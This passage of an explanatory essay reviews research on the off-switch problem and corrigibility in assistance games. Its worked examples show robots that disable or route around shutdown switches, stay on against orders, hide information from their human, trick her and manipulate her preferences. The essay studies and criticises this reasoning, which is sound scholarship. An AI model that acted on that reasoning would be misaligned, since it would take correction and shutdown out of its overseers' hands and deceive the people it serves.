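A robot can also value information without valuing Alice's switch if it can get the information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human is the only source of information about U. In the hall, the robot could open the box and read the papers. If it then knew for certain what they were, deciding alone would be worth 8, while deferring to an Alice who errs one time in ten would be worth 6.8. If the robot thought she might switch it off before it had finished reading,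 it would have a reason to disable the switch, read the papers and then decide.

### What it costs to ask

In the off-switch game, Alice's attention is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, examine what happens when it isn't. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game defined earlier, and a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or turn it off.)

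As with the question about milk, the robot asks only if the answer is worth more than the interruption. An answer about the box is worth 4 points if the judge is perfect and 2.8 if the judge errs one time in ten. Most household decisions have much less at stake. Suppose clearing away a mug is worth +1 with a probability of 0.99 and −2 with a probability of 0.01, because Alice might still be drinking from it. Asking gains 0.02 points, and almost any interruption would lose more than that. Freedman and Gleave describe a robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug, rinses each plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be practically useless, even though it would never do anything its owner objected to.

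They therefore doubt that people should want a robot that always asks. A better robot would sometimes act without checking but still stop when told to. This is weaker than the original result, in which the robot waits for permission every time, but the robot would still ask when enough is at stake. For example, a one in a thousand chance of doing 10,000 points of damage is an expected loss of 10, so the robot should ask first, provided it has noticed the risk.

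Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds, which creates a different problem. In the original game, a robot that shuts down gives up only the action Alice has just rejected, because the game is over anyway. In a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, the robot might propose one and Alice might tell it to switch off. The robot then knows that this action is bad, but believes the other is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5 each time. If it stays on, it can propose the other action in the next round and, if she approves, repeat it until the end. This is worth 0.5 × 99 × 5 = 247.5 on average, against 0 for switching off. So the robot does nothing for the rest of the round and stays on, against her instructions.

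Their remedy is to give Alice a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. Alice would say "wait" if she wanted the robot to try something else, so the robot can now infer from "off" that nothing it could do would be worth doing. It then has no reason to stay on. The remedy works only if Alice knows what else the robot might propose.

Over many rounds, the robot may also propose long plans whose steps depend on what happens, and people judge these less reliably than single actions. Freedman and Gleave suggest having the robot ask about one small step at a time. This makes Alice's answers more accurate, but it takes more of her time because she has to answer many more questions.

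They argue in defence that the robots in their examples that disobey a shutdown order typically pause, look for more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan Alice has just rejected. Deference may therefore "fail gracefully", and they propose studying degrees of it instead of asking whether a machine has it or not. This describes their small examples fairly, but a robot that stays on because it has thought of something better to do has taken the decision about shutdown away from Alice, and its next idea may not be cautious.

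### When the robot knows things that the human doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice knows everything relevant that the robot knows. But people worry about shutdown mainly with very capable machines, which would probably know a lot that their owners don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, keeps the three options but lets each player see only part of the situation. In this game Alice is perfectly rational, asking is free and there is only one round, so none of the problems above arises.

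In one of their examples, Alice wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, written for either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
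|---|---|---|
| Alice has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Alice has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, Alice learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Across the four cases, the pair earn an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

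They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Alice replies as before, but her replies are now always right, because she refuses the −5 and accepts the +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best they can do. The assistant has to bypass Alice on legacy code to achieve this, even though she never makes a mistake with the information she has.

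Garber and colleagues prove that if Alice knows everything the assistant knows, always asking is one of the best policies, and that if the assistant knows everything Alice knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, they found cases where the assistant defers less when Alice knows more, and others where it defers less when it has less information itself.

For the better informed human, they change the example so that Alice may have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

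| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose Alice can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is a 1, because running the code is then bad on average for either type, and agrees if it is a 2. The assistant does best by always asking, and the pair earn (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If Alice can see the full version number, she should refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 for type B, which adds 3 to the total. But those answers are wrong for type A, where 1.0 is good and 1.1 is bad. Asking about type A would now earn −2 + 3 = 1 across the three versions, while running it without asking earns 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. So the assistant stops asking about type A, and the average rises to 8/6, about 1.33. Alice's extra knowledge lets her give better answers about one type of code, and the assistant avoids asking her about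 the other because those answers wouldn't suit that type.

A less informed machine can defer less for a related reason. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert and knows which she is. Fixing few, some or many bugs is worth +2, +3 or +4 to a novice and −4, −1 or +2 to an expert. An assistant that can count the bugs asks first when there are few or some, since only a novice should accept, and goes ahead without asking when there are many, since both kinds of programmer benefit.

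If the assistant can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, it must treat "some" and "many" the same way. Going ahead without asking in both cases loses 1 when the expert has some bugs but gains 2 when the expert has many, so the assistant now asks only when there are few. The average payoff falls from 11/6 to 10/6. In this example, hiding information from the assistant to make it more deferential would have the opposite effect.

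One reply is that the assistant should tell Alice what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies. In the file example, Alice would then make the right choice in all four cases and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But a limited ability to communicate can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an assistant with three possible observations always defers if it can't send messages. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to distinguish two of its observations and acts alone on the third, which can be by far the most common. With three messages, it always defers again.

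A defender could also argue that this behavior is acceptable, since the assistant bypasses Alice only when doing so gives her a higher average payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in such a model may not include everything she cares about, so a designer might reasonably accept a lower average payoff for a machine that defers more. They also say they don't know how often cases like theirs occur in the real world.

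### Interfering with what the human sees

An assistant that knows more than Alice may also be able to control what she knows when she decides. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), another paper Russell co-authored, examines whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever hide information from her. It counts an action as interference if it gives her a less informative view than some other action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant might interfere.

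An assistant might hide information from Alice because it has no better way to tell her something. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Alice sees fewer versions but makes a better choice. If she knows that the assistant does this, she also learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

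The assistant might also want to find out what Alice prefers. In another example, she must choose between two computers, both optimised for ordinary processors. She cares a little about the brand of processor and a lot about whether a machine is optimised for graphics chips, and the assistant will later have to choose a machine for her. It can make one of the two look as if it were optimised for graphics chips and watch which she picks. She may end up with the brand she likes less, but the assistant learns her preference about graphics chips, which matters more to her. Most people would call this a trick, even though it is meant to benefit her.

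The remaining reason is human error. Alice chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. With the summary, she always chooses between an average of 4 and 0. With the manual, she chooses between 7 and 0 half the time and between 1 and 0 the other half, and she often chooses wrongly when the difference is small. Under the standard model of noisy choice that Emmons and colleagues use, she earns about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

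In the off-switch case, Alice's approval may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it looks. She might approve a proposal based on a description that the assistant has edited to help her reach the decision it believes is correct.

Emmons and colleagues also have results that favour the defenders. If the assistant has no private information and Alice plays her best strategy, it never needs to interfere. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. Alice can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, so the pair score 0. With a log she runs it only when the installation has worked, and they score 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on, although this will expose its failures. Earlier work, by contrast, had found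 that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

Free and unlimited communication in both directions also removes the need to hide information or to trick Alice into revealing her preferences. Emmons and colleagues don't expect this to solve the problem in practice, because reading messages takes time, and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. In their simulations, an assistant with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, even though this also destroyed information only the human had.

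## What happens when the uncertainty runs out or the machine is wrong

Alice's robot asks her about the box of papers because it might be wrong about them and she would know. But the robot keeps learning. Suppose it notices over a few weeks that she files her tax records in a cabinet, and its probability that the papers are rubbish rises from 0.8 to 0.98. Throwing the box out is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring to her is worth

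0.98 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.02 × ε × 20 = 9.8 − 10.2ε.

The two are equal when ε is about 0.04. When the robot was 80 per cent sure, it did better without Alice only if she was wrong more than one time in three. Now it does better without her if she is wrong more than one time in twenty-five, and many people make mistakes in their own paperwork more often than that.

### How deference ends

A machine playing an assistance game gathers evidence about what people want until nothing it could still learn would justify the effort and delay of finding out. It may still be uncertain, but because it expects to learn no more, it acts as if it were certain. Critics of Russell's proposal call this the problem of fully updated deference.

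An order to stop is still evidence at this point, but it may be too weak to change the robot's decision. Suppose Alice errs one time in ten and shouts "stop" as the robot picks up the box. The probability that the papers are rubbish and she shouts by mistake is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, and the probability that they are tax records and she is right to shout is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Her shout raises the robot's probability of tax records from 0.02 to 0.018/0.116, or about 0.16. Throwing the box out is still worth about 5.3, so the robot carries on.

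A machine that expects to become more certain can have a reason to disable its off switch while it is still quite unsure what Alice wants. Suppose the robot is only 80 per cent sure that the box is rubbish. It expects that a month of watching Alice will leave it either 98 per cent sure of rubbish, with probability 0.8, or 92 per cent sure of tax records, with probability 0.2. In the first case it will throw the box out, which is worth 9.4, and in the second it will leave the box alone, which is worth 0. The plan is therefore worth 0.8 × 9.4 = 7.52, while asking Alice today is worth 6.8 if she errs one time in ten. So the robot prefers to watch for a month and then decide alone, and it would give up as much as 0.72 to make sure that she can't switch it off in the meantime.

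Here the robot gets its evidence from Alice herself, so she can't easily withhold it. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows, and a machine that watches people for long enough may come close to knowing that much.

How much this matters depends on what the machine has learned. If the robot's 98 per cent figure is accurate, it will judge 49 boxes in 50 correctly, while Alice will judge 45 correctly. She is then better off if it ignores her, even if she dislikes that. The robot should still keep listening for facts it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know somebody's preferences exactly and still do something disastrous because it lacks a key piece of information. It might not know, for example, that Alice put her passport in the box that morning.

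Now suppose the 98 per cent is wrong because the robot's model of Alice assumes that she files consistently. She doesn't, and the box is full of tax records. If she errs one time in twenty, the robot calculates that deferring is worth 9.29 and acting 9.4, so it acts without asking her, for an expected gain of 0.11. It actually loses 20, whereas deferring would have lost 1 on average.

A correctly specified robot would also make this mistake occasionally, but a misspecified one makes it with every box because further evidence doesn't correct the error. It treats each of Alice's protests as a mistake on her part, and it resists her most when her need to stop it is greatest.

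### Carey's faulty robots

Carey builds a game around an error of this kind. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Only the human knows θ, so she tells the robot what to do. But there is a one in ten chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That formula gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so this robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it and whatever it believes about θ.

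In 5 per cent of games, θ = 1 and a faulty robot loses 50, which lowers its average by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this, since the robot gains at most 2 in each.

Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the robot starts down the risky path but before it does the damage. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, it compares a value of 0 for stopping with 54 for continuing, so it continues. If the designers hard-wire the switch, the human can first order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it ignores her. Working robots then yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

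Hard-wiring helps only until the robot finds a way around the switch, and Carey tries two ways of paying it not to.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Carries on | No |
| Shutdown is hard-wired | Stops | Yes |
| Hard-wired, but the robot can avoid the switch | Avoids it | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Stops, but so does the working robot | No, she gets 0 |
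| The same, with a reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expected to earn | Stops if avoiding the switch costs a little, and avoids it if that gains a little | Only if avoiding it costs something |

The small gain in the last row is plausible because a robot might find another use for the parts or computing power that the shutdown mechanism takes up.

A defender of Russell's approach can object that Carey's robot assigns zero probability to the plus sign being a mistake. Suppose it instead assigned that a 10 per cent probability and assumed, in line with Carey's set-up, that people give the wrong order at most one time in two hundred. If the plus were right, the human should always order the risky action and would order the safe one only by mistake. If the minus were right, she would order the safe one about half the time. A single order to play safe then raises the probability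 of the minus sign from 0.1 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0045), or about 0.92, which is enough to make the robot obey.

Carey replies that designers can't build in uncertainty everywhere it might be needed. An error in the prior, in how the machine discounts the future or in how it tells one action from another could do similar damage. Reasoning about all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable, so designers will use shortcuts, which can have bugs too.

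Testing the machine's model before trusting it doesn't fully solve this. Carey considers a proposal from Milli and colleagues in which a robot follows orders for a trial period and takes over only if its model has predicted them well. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one when acting alone. The human keeps ordering the better one. Each order seems to match the robot's prediction, so the robot concludes that its model is perfect, takes over, and does the worse action from then on.

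Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the machine is badly wrong. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey thought a system like this could probably be described within the framework of assistance games, but didn't describe one.

### Yudkowsky and Russell

Carey put the errors in on purpose. Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a real machine would end up with an error it couldn't unlearn. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander set out Yudkowsky's argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published a short exchange between the two men.

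Alexander imagines a powerful machine that assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. The machine could pick one of the other two and have a 50% chance of being right, or make some of each and get half the value for certain. Letting people switch it off is better if it expects what they do next to be worth more than half of the best it could achieve. If a million possibilities remained instead of two, switching off would be better even if it expected people to achieve only a tiny fraction of that best.

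Yudkowsky objects that the machine could instead refuse to be switched off, keep learning until it knows which possibility is true, and then act on it. In Alexander's version, the machine asks people for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, kills everybody and fills the universe with red paperclips. The machine does care about the colour, but the paperclips were a mistake in its goal from the start, and nothing people say about colour will correct that.

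Part of the exchange is about whether anyone could give a neural network such a goal, and the rest is about machines that already have one.

Alexander had argued that learning preferences only moves the difficulty to the rule by which the machine infers what people want. People don't have neat utility functions, so somebody must write that rule and get it right the first time. Russell thought this missed the point. He compared it to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that nobody knows such a rule, and that a machine with the wrong one will resist having it changed, as it would with any other goal.

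Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when deference ends. Russell described a machine that starts with a weak prior and narrows it gradually. He said it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing as long as it might learn more. Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

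Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action like any other, so unless the machine is already certain what people would decide, it should propose to keep observing and let them refuse. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, "what's the issue?" This reply works well for the original off-switch game, in which the human never errs and the game ends after one move. It is weaker in the longer games of Freedman and Gleave, where a robot can stay on against orders because shutting down would make it miss all the later rounds. Even if observing is harmless in itself, staying on to observe may do harm if people wanted to switch the machine off to repair it.

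Russell's strongest reply is that a machine could become certain of something as bad as paperclips only if its designers had given zero prior probability to everything else that people might want. He added that a prior that excludes people's true preferences might still include something close to them. If pursuing the machine's goal gave people 99.9 per cent of the value they would have got from pursuing their true preferences, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts.

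Yudkowsky doubts that anybody could come that close. He expects that any rule people now know how to state will settle on an average far from human values, and that a machine maximising this average will destroy everything people care about. Even with a perfect rule, people couldn't correct the machine, though they would never need to. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

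Alexander didn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He said Yudkowsky is right if the machine could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected, and Russell is right otherwise.

Russell is right that Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero and that a good prior leaves nothing important at zero. But a machine can be beyond correction even when its prior includes the truth. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, the most helpful move a person can make raises the robot's probability of the right shape from b to only 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below a third. So a robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will finish that shape whatever the person does. This happens because the robot's model of the human assumes that the person builds as if alone. More evidence might correct the robot in a longer game,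 but evidence makes some errors worse. For example, a robot that mistook Alice's sighs for pleasure would become more confident with each sigh that it was doing what she wanted.

The disagreement about near misses is partly about what "near" means. Russell measures the error by how much value people lose, which makes a small error harmless by definition. Alexander says that even a goal 0.1 per cent different from the true one raises the same worry, and Yudkowsky fears that a small error in the goal could produce an enormous loss. Suppose a robot has 100 hours a month to divide among ten jobs for Alice, and each job is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The robot does best by spending 10 hours on each, for a total value of 31.6. If the designers leave one job off the list, the robot spends about 11 hours on each of the other nine, for a total of 30, or 95 per cent of the best.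 But if the missing job is giving Alice her heart medicine, the other nine are worth nothing to her without it. How much Alice loses from the omission therefore depends on whether more of one thing can make up for the loss of another.

### A thousand years to learn one fact

Rohin Shah takes a position between them. He sees nothing wrong with a machine that refuses to be switched off, as long as it has understood people correctly. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents were dead, but parents who want the best for the toddler won't act on that wish.

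He also doesn't mind that an assistant eventually acts as though its goal were fixed. People distrust fixed goals because they expect the designers to get them wrong, but an assistant would put enormous effort into getting its goal right. If it had a billion years ahead of it, a thousand-year delay would use up a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it taught the assistant a fact with more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards. An assistant that reasoned this way wouldn't hurry to stop learning.

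This answers the worry that a machine might settle too early. It doesn't help a machine with the wrong model of humans, which could spend the thousand years becoming more confident of its mistake. Shah himself makes an exception for such misspecification. He worries that assistance games have narrow safety margins, so that a slight error in the human model might lead to a slightly wrong goal and then to catastrophe. He also agrees that the margins are narrower because people couldn't switch such a machine off.

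He isn't sure how likely this is, because a machine would have to misread people very badly to miss all the evidence that they don't want to be murdered. That is less reassuring about subtler matters. People's everyday behavior reveals little about which distant future they would choose, since hardly anything they do affects it. Shah replies that people can also tell the machine what they want. The machine would then need a good model of when to believe them, and he thinks researchers might be able to build one if they worked on it long enough.

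### Deference without uncertainty about preferences

Yudkowsky's side wants a machine to doubt itself more deeply than an assistance game requires. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a machine that suspects its own formula for learning from people may be wrong and therefore lets them watch and correct it. This suspicion is hard to formalize. If the designers express it as a probability, the machine will include it in its calculations with all the others and may still conclude that it should go ahead.

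Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the danger is easy to overstate. He compares a machine to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent's preferences may likewise change once somebody objects. A human request to shut down is credible evidence that something terrible may happen if the machine keeps running, so a machine that cares about avoiding catastrophe should often comply.

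The box of papers example partly supports him. At 98 per cent confidence, with an Alice who errs one time in ten, the robot ignored her shout because it stood to lose only 20. It would have stopped if it had stood to lose more than about 54. A machine therefore keeps deferring for longer when it has more to lose, as long as it recognises the stakes. Carey's faulty robot would have counted a loss of 54 as a gain of 54, so a bigger loss would have made it more likely to go ahead. Thorstad would answer that somebody has to show that advanced machines are likely to be so badly confused about what people want, even after people have told them emphatically, and Yudkowsky's side of the 2022 exchange asserts this more than it shows it.

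Other researchers have tried to make machines defer to humans regardless of what the machines believe about human preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Being switched off makes a history shorter, so such an agent has no preference between being switched off and staying on, whatever else it wants. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained small agents of this kind in 2026. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that made the game longer, for example from two steps to five. They learned to collect coins well in whatever time they had, but chose between the short game and the long one more or less at random.

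Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. Even if the long game offers a thousand more coins, they choose it only about half the time. A household robot that behaved the same way might not plug itself in. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Thorstad thinks designers should find out how much machines really resist shutdown before making them less useful to prevent that resistance.

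*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify a goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept changes to that goal. The method applies to any goal, whereas the off-switch game's result holds only for a machine that already aims at what humans want, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

Another approach is to rank obedience above everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no machine maximising a single running total of reward can meet a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every environment. The proof gives the machine an action that permanently replaces its rewards with a figure more than twice as high as any it could otherwise earn. A machine that values the figure itself has a reason to take that action, but an assistant that valued what Alice cares about should be able to resist it. The paper's remedy could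 still be useful for both. It separates the rewards for safety from the reward for the task and ranks the safety rewards strictly above it, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for interfering with the switch.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines a similar ranking with the assistance game. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one kind of value adds up to even a little of another. The robot still learns what the human wants, but it treats her command to shut down separately from her other preferences. It must never block a shutdown she has ordered or cause one she hasn't.

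With these rankings, designers have less to misspecify. They no longer need to describe everything that people care about, but they do need to define what counts as blocking a shutdown. A definition that covered only touching the switch would miss Carey's robot, which took a route around it.

A strict ranking also makes the machine less useful when it is right. At 98 per cent confidence, a robot that always defers to an Alice who errs one time in ten averages 8.78 per box instead of 9.4, a loss of 0.62. If the robot is misspecified and the box really holds her tax records, deferring improves the average result by 18. The ranking therefore does more good than harm on average if the chance of such an error is more than about one in thirty. The robot's designers can make this calculation, but a misspecified robot can't, because it doesn't account for the possibility that it is misspecified.

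## Whether behaviour can show a machine what people want

In the games so far, Alice has always had definite preferences, and the robot has only had to learn them. Russell's first premise requires real people to have preferences that a machine can serve, and his third requires their behaviour to reveal those preferences. According to BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, researchers on assistance games see "understanding the preferences of real humans" and "satisfying the preferences of many humans" as their two main difficulties.

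### How a mistake becomes a wish

To learn from Alice's choices, a robot needs a human model. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If U(c) is the expected utility of option c, the probability that she chooses it is

P(c) = exp(β U(c)) / Σ exp(β U(c′)),

where the sum runs over all her options c′ and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. Suppose tea is worth 2 to her and coffee 1. With β = 1, she chooses tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. With β = 0 she chooses at random, and with β = 3 she chooses tea 95 per cent of the time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that researchers have extended the same formula to stated preferences and to speech.

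The formula treats mistakes as random, so they should average out over time, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose Alice asks the robot to wake her at six for a run, and the robot is 90 per cent sure that she would rather run than lie in. Her preferred option is worth one point more to her than the other. With β = 1, the robot expects people who would rather run to stay in bed on 27 per cent of mornings, and people who would rather lie in to do so on 73 per cent. Alice presses snooze five mornings in a row. Each press multiplies the odds that she prefers to lie in by about 2.7, so by the fifth morning the robot is 94 per cent sure that she does, and it stops waking her.

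Alice still wants to run, but she is weak-willed at six in the morning. Suppose the robot allowed for this by assuming a person would press snooze 80 per cent of the time if they wanted to run and 95 per cent of the time if they didn't. After the same five mornings, it would still be 79 per cent sure that she wanted to run.

Researchers have built models of particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but a list of known biases may leave out an important one. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell describes real people as "computationally limited, irrational", and notes that their emotions affect their behaviour but also reveal their preferences. If Alice is annoyed with herself at breakfast, her annoyance is also evidence of what she wants. These problems are hard, but better psychology and more data could reduce them.

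### What watching people can't settle

A more ambitious approach is for the robot to learn Alice's preferences and her biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. Their result holds even if the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help.

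Suppose Alice drinks coffee every morning. Each row below explains this equally well.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Coffee | She does what gets her what she wants |
| To avoid coffee | She reliably does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing at all | She follows fixed habits |
| To do whatever she is about to do | She does what she wants at that moment |

The general proof uses a planner that produces Alice's actual behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Paired with this planner, every reward function is compatible with everything she does.

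Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this doesn't help. The "fixed habits" explanation needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself. The "opposite" explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the habits one, because it has to describe each of Alice's biases and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

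They give a less contrived example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

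Friends could probably tell which it was by watching her on other evenings, but they would rely on assumptions about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Because people often agree about each other's motives, they must share some of these assumptions. But they don't share all of them. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

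One candidate is resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest it may rule out the perverse explanations. Under this assumption, the robot would also give more weight to decisions Alice has thought about for longer, such as her plan to go running. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

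The theorem defeats only the strong form of the third premise, that behaviour is enough by itself. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, evidence never changes the relative probability of two explanations that make identical predictions. A robot that starts out treating the sensible explanation as 99 times as likely as the opposite one will still do so after a thousand cups of coffee, and it will go on making coffee. Behaviour is still evidence for a machine with a reasonable model of humans. But its designers have to supply part of that model, and the machine can't detect an error in that part from any amount of data. Such an error could also permanently end the machine's deference.

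### Options that people can't compare

Alice has two job offers. The one near her mother scores 8 for family and 3 for money, and the other scores 3 for family and 9 for money. If she adds the scores using weights that sum to 1, she should take the job near her mother when the weight on family is above 6/11, or about 0.55. But she may have no settled weight. If it wavers around 0.55, her preference will switch between the two jobs.

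In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model a person who has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies at random from one occasion to the next. They prove that this person looks to the robot like someone who makes mistakes, even if she is perfectly rational. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain what such a person wants never defers to her. Forcing people to choose can therefore remove a reason for the robot to defer to them, even when they have made no mistakes. Developers usually force such choices when they collect feedback for chatbots.

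The remedy is to let Alice say that she can't compare the options. The robot then keeps a separate score for each thing she values, and treats one option as better than another only if it is better on every score. Benavoli and his co-authors prove that, if Alice is rational, no other action is better than deferring in this sense. This is weaker than the original result, because the robot may also be unable to compare acting alone with deferring.

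In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that this only postpones the problem, since something must eventually choose between the jobs. The robot can leave that choice to Alice, which is surely right for a job offer. But Spizzirri replies that people can't make every such decision for a machine that faces a great many of them. Incomplete preferences mean that a single number can't describe everything Alice wants, but a machine can still serve her. The remaining problem is the practical one of how often to ask her.

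### Preferences that a machine can change

Unlike θ in the formal game, real preferences change, and a machine may change them. Suppose a robot cooks for a woman who rates proper meals at 6 a day and instant noodles at 2. After a month of noodles, she would be used to them and rate them at 9. Judged by the preferences she has at the time, a year of noodles is worth 30 × 2 + 335 × 9 = 3,075, against 2,190 for proper meals. Judged by the preferences she started with, the noodles are worth only 730. A robot designed to satisfy her preferences needs to know whether to use the ones she started with or the ones she has at the time.

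Assuming that her preferences are fixed doesn't avoid the problem, because a robot that did so might see her enjoying noodles in March and conclude that she had always liked them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal model in which the AI's actions can change the human's reward function, so different versions of the same person may judge the same event differently. It shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward the AI for questionable influence in such settings.

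The robot also cannot always go by her original preferences, because it would then resist changes she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes set out to change what they value, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. People also learn to put up with oppression because they have known nothing else, and few would want a machine to treat the resulting preferences as final. The designers need a rule for which changes are legitimate, but there is no agreed one.

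A machine that is almost sure manipulation is wrong may still have a reason to manipulate. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can replace a person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 10 to Alice, and the machine could change her so that a day of staring at a wall is worth 2,000 to her. The machine is 99 per cent sure that the new preferences wouldn't count, in which case that day would be worth 0. The expected value of changing her is still 20 (0.01 × 2,000), twice that of leaving her alone.

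They also show that if Alice isn't fully rational, the machine always gains by overriding her behaviour, if only to make her pursue her own goals more effectively. They call this the darker side of the argument that robots shouldn't always obey. They add that their model doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would want to protect.

In his 2024 talk, Russell called the plasticity of human preferences "one of the major philosophical problems". He wants to avoid machines that satisfy people by manipulating their preferences. He reported only some progress towards understanding the problem, and offered no rule for telling manipulation from legitimate influence.

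### Many people

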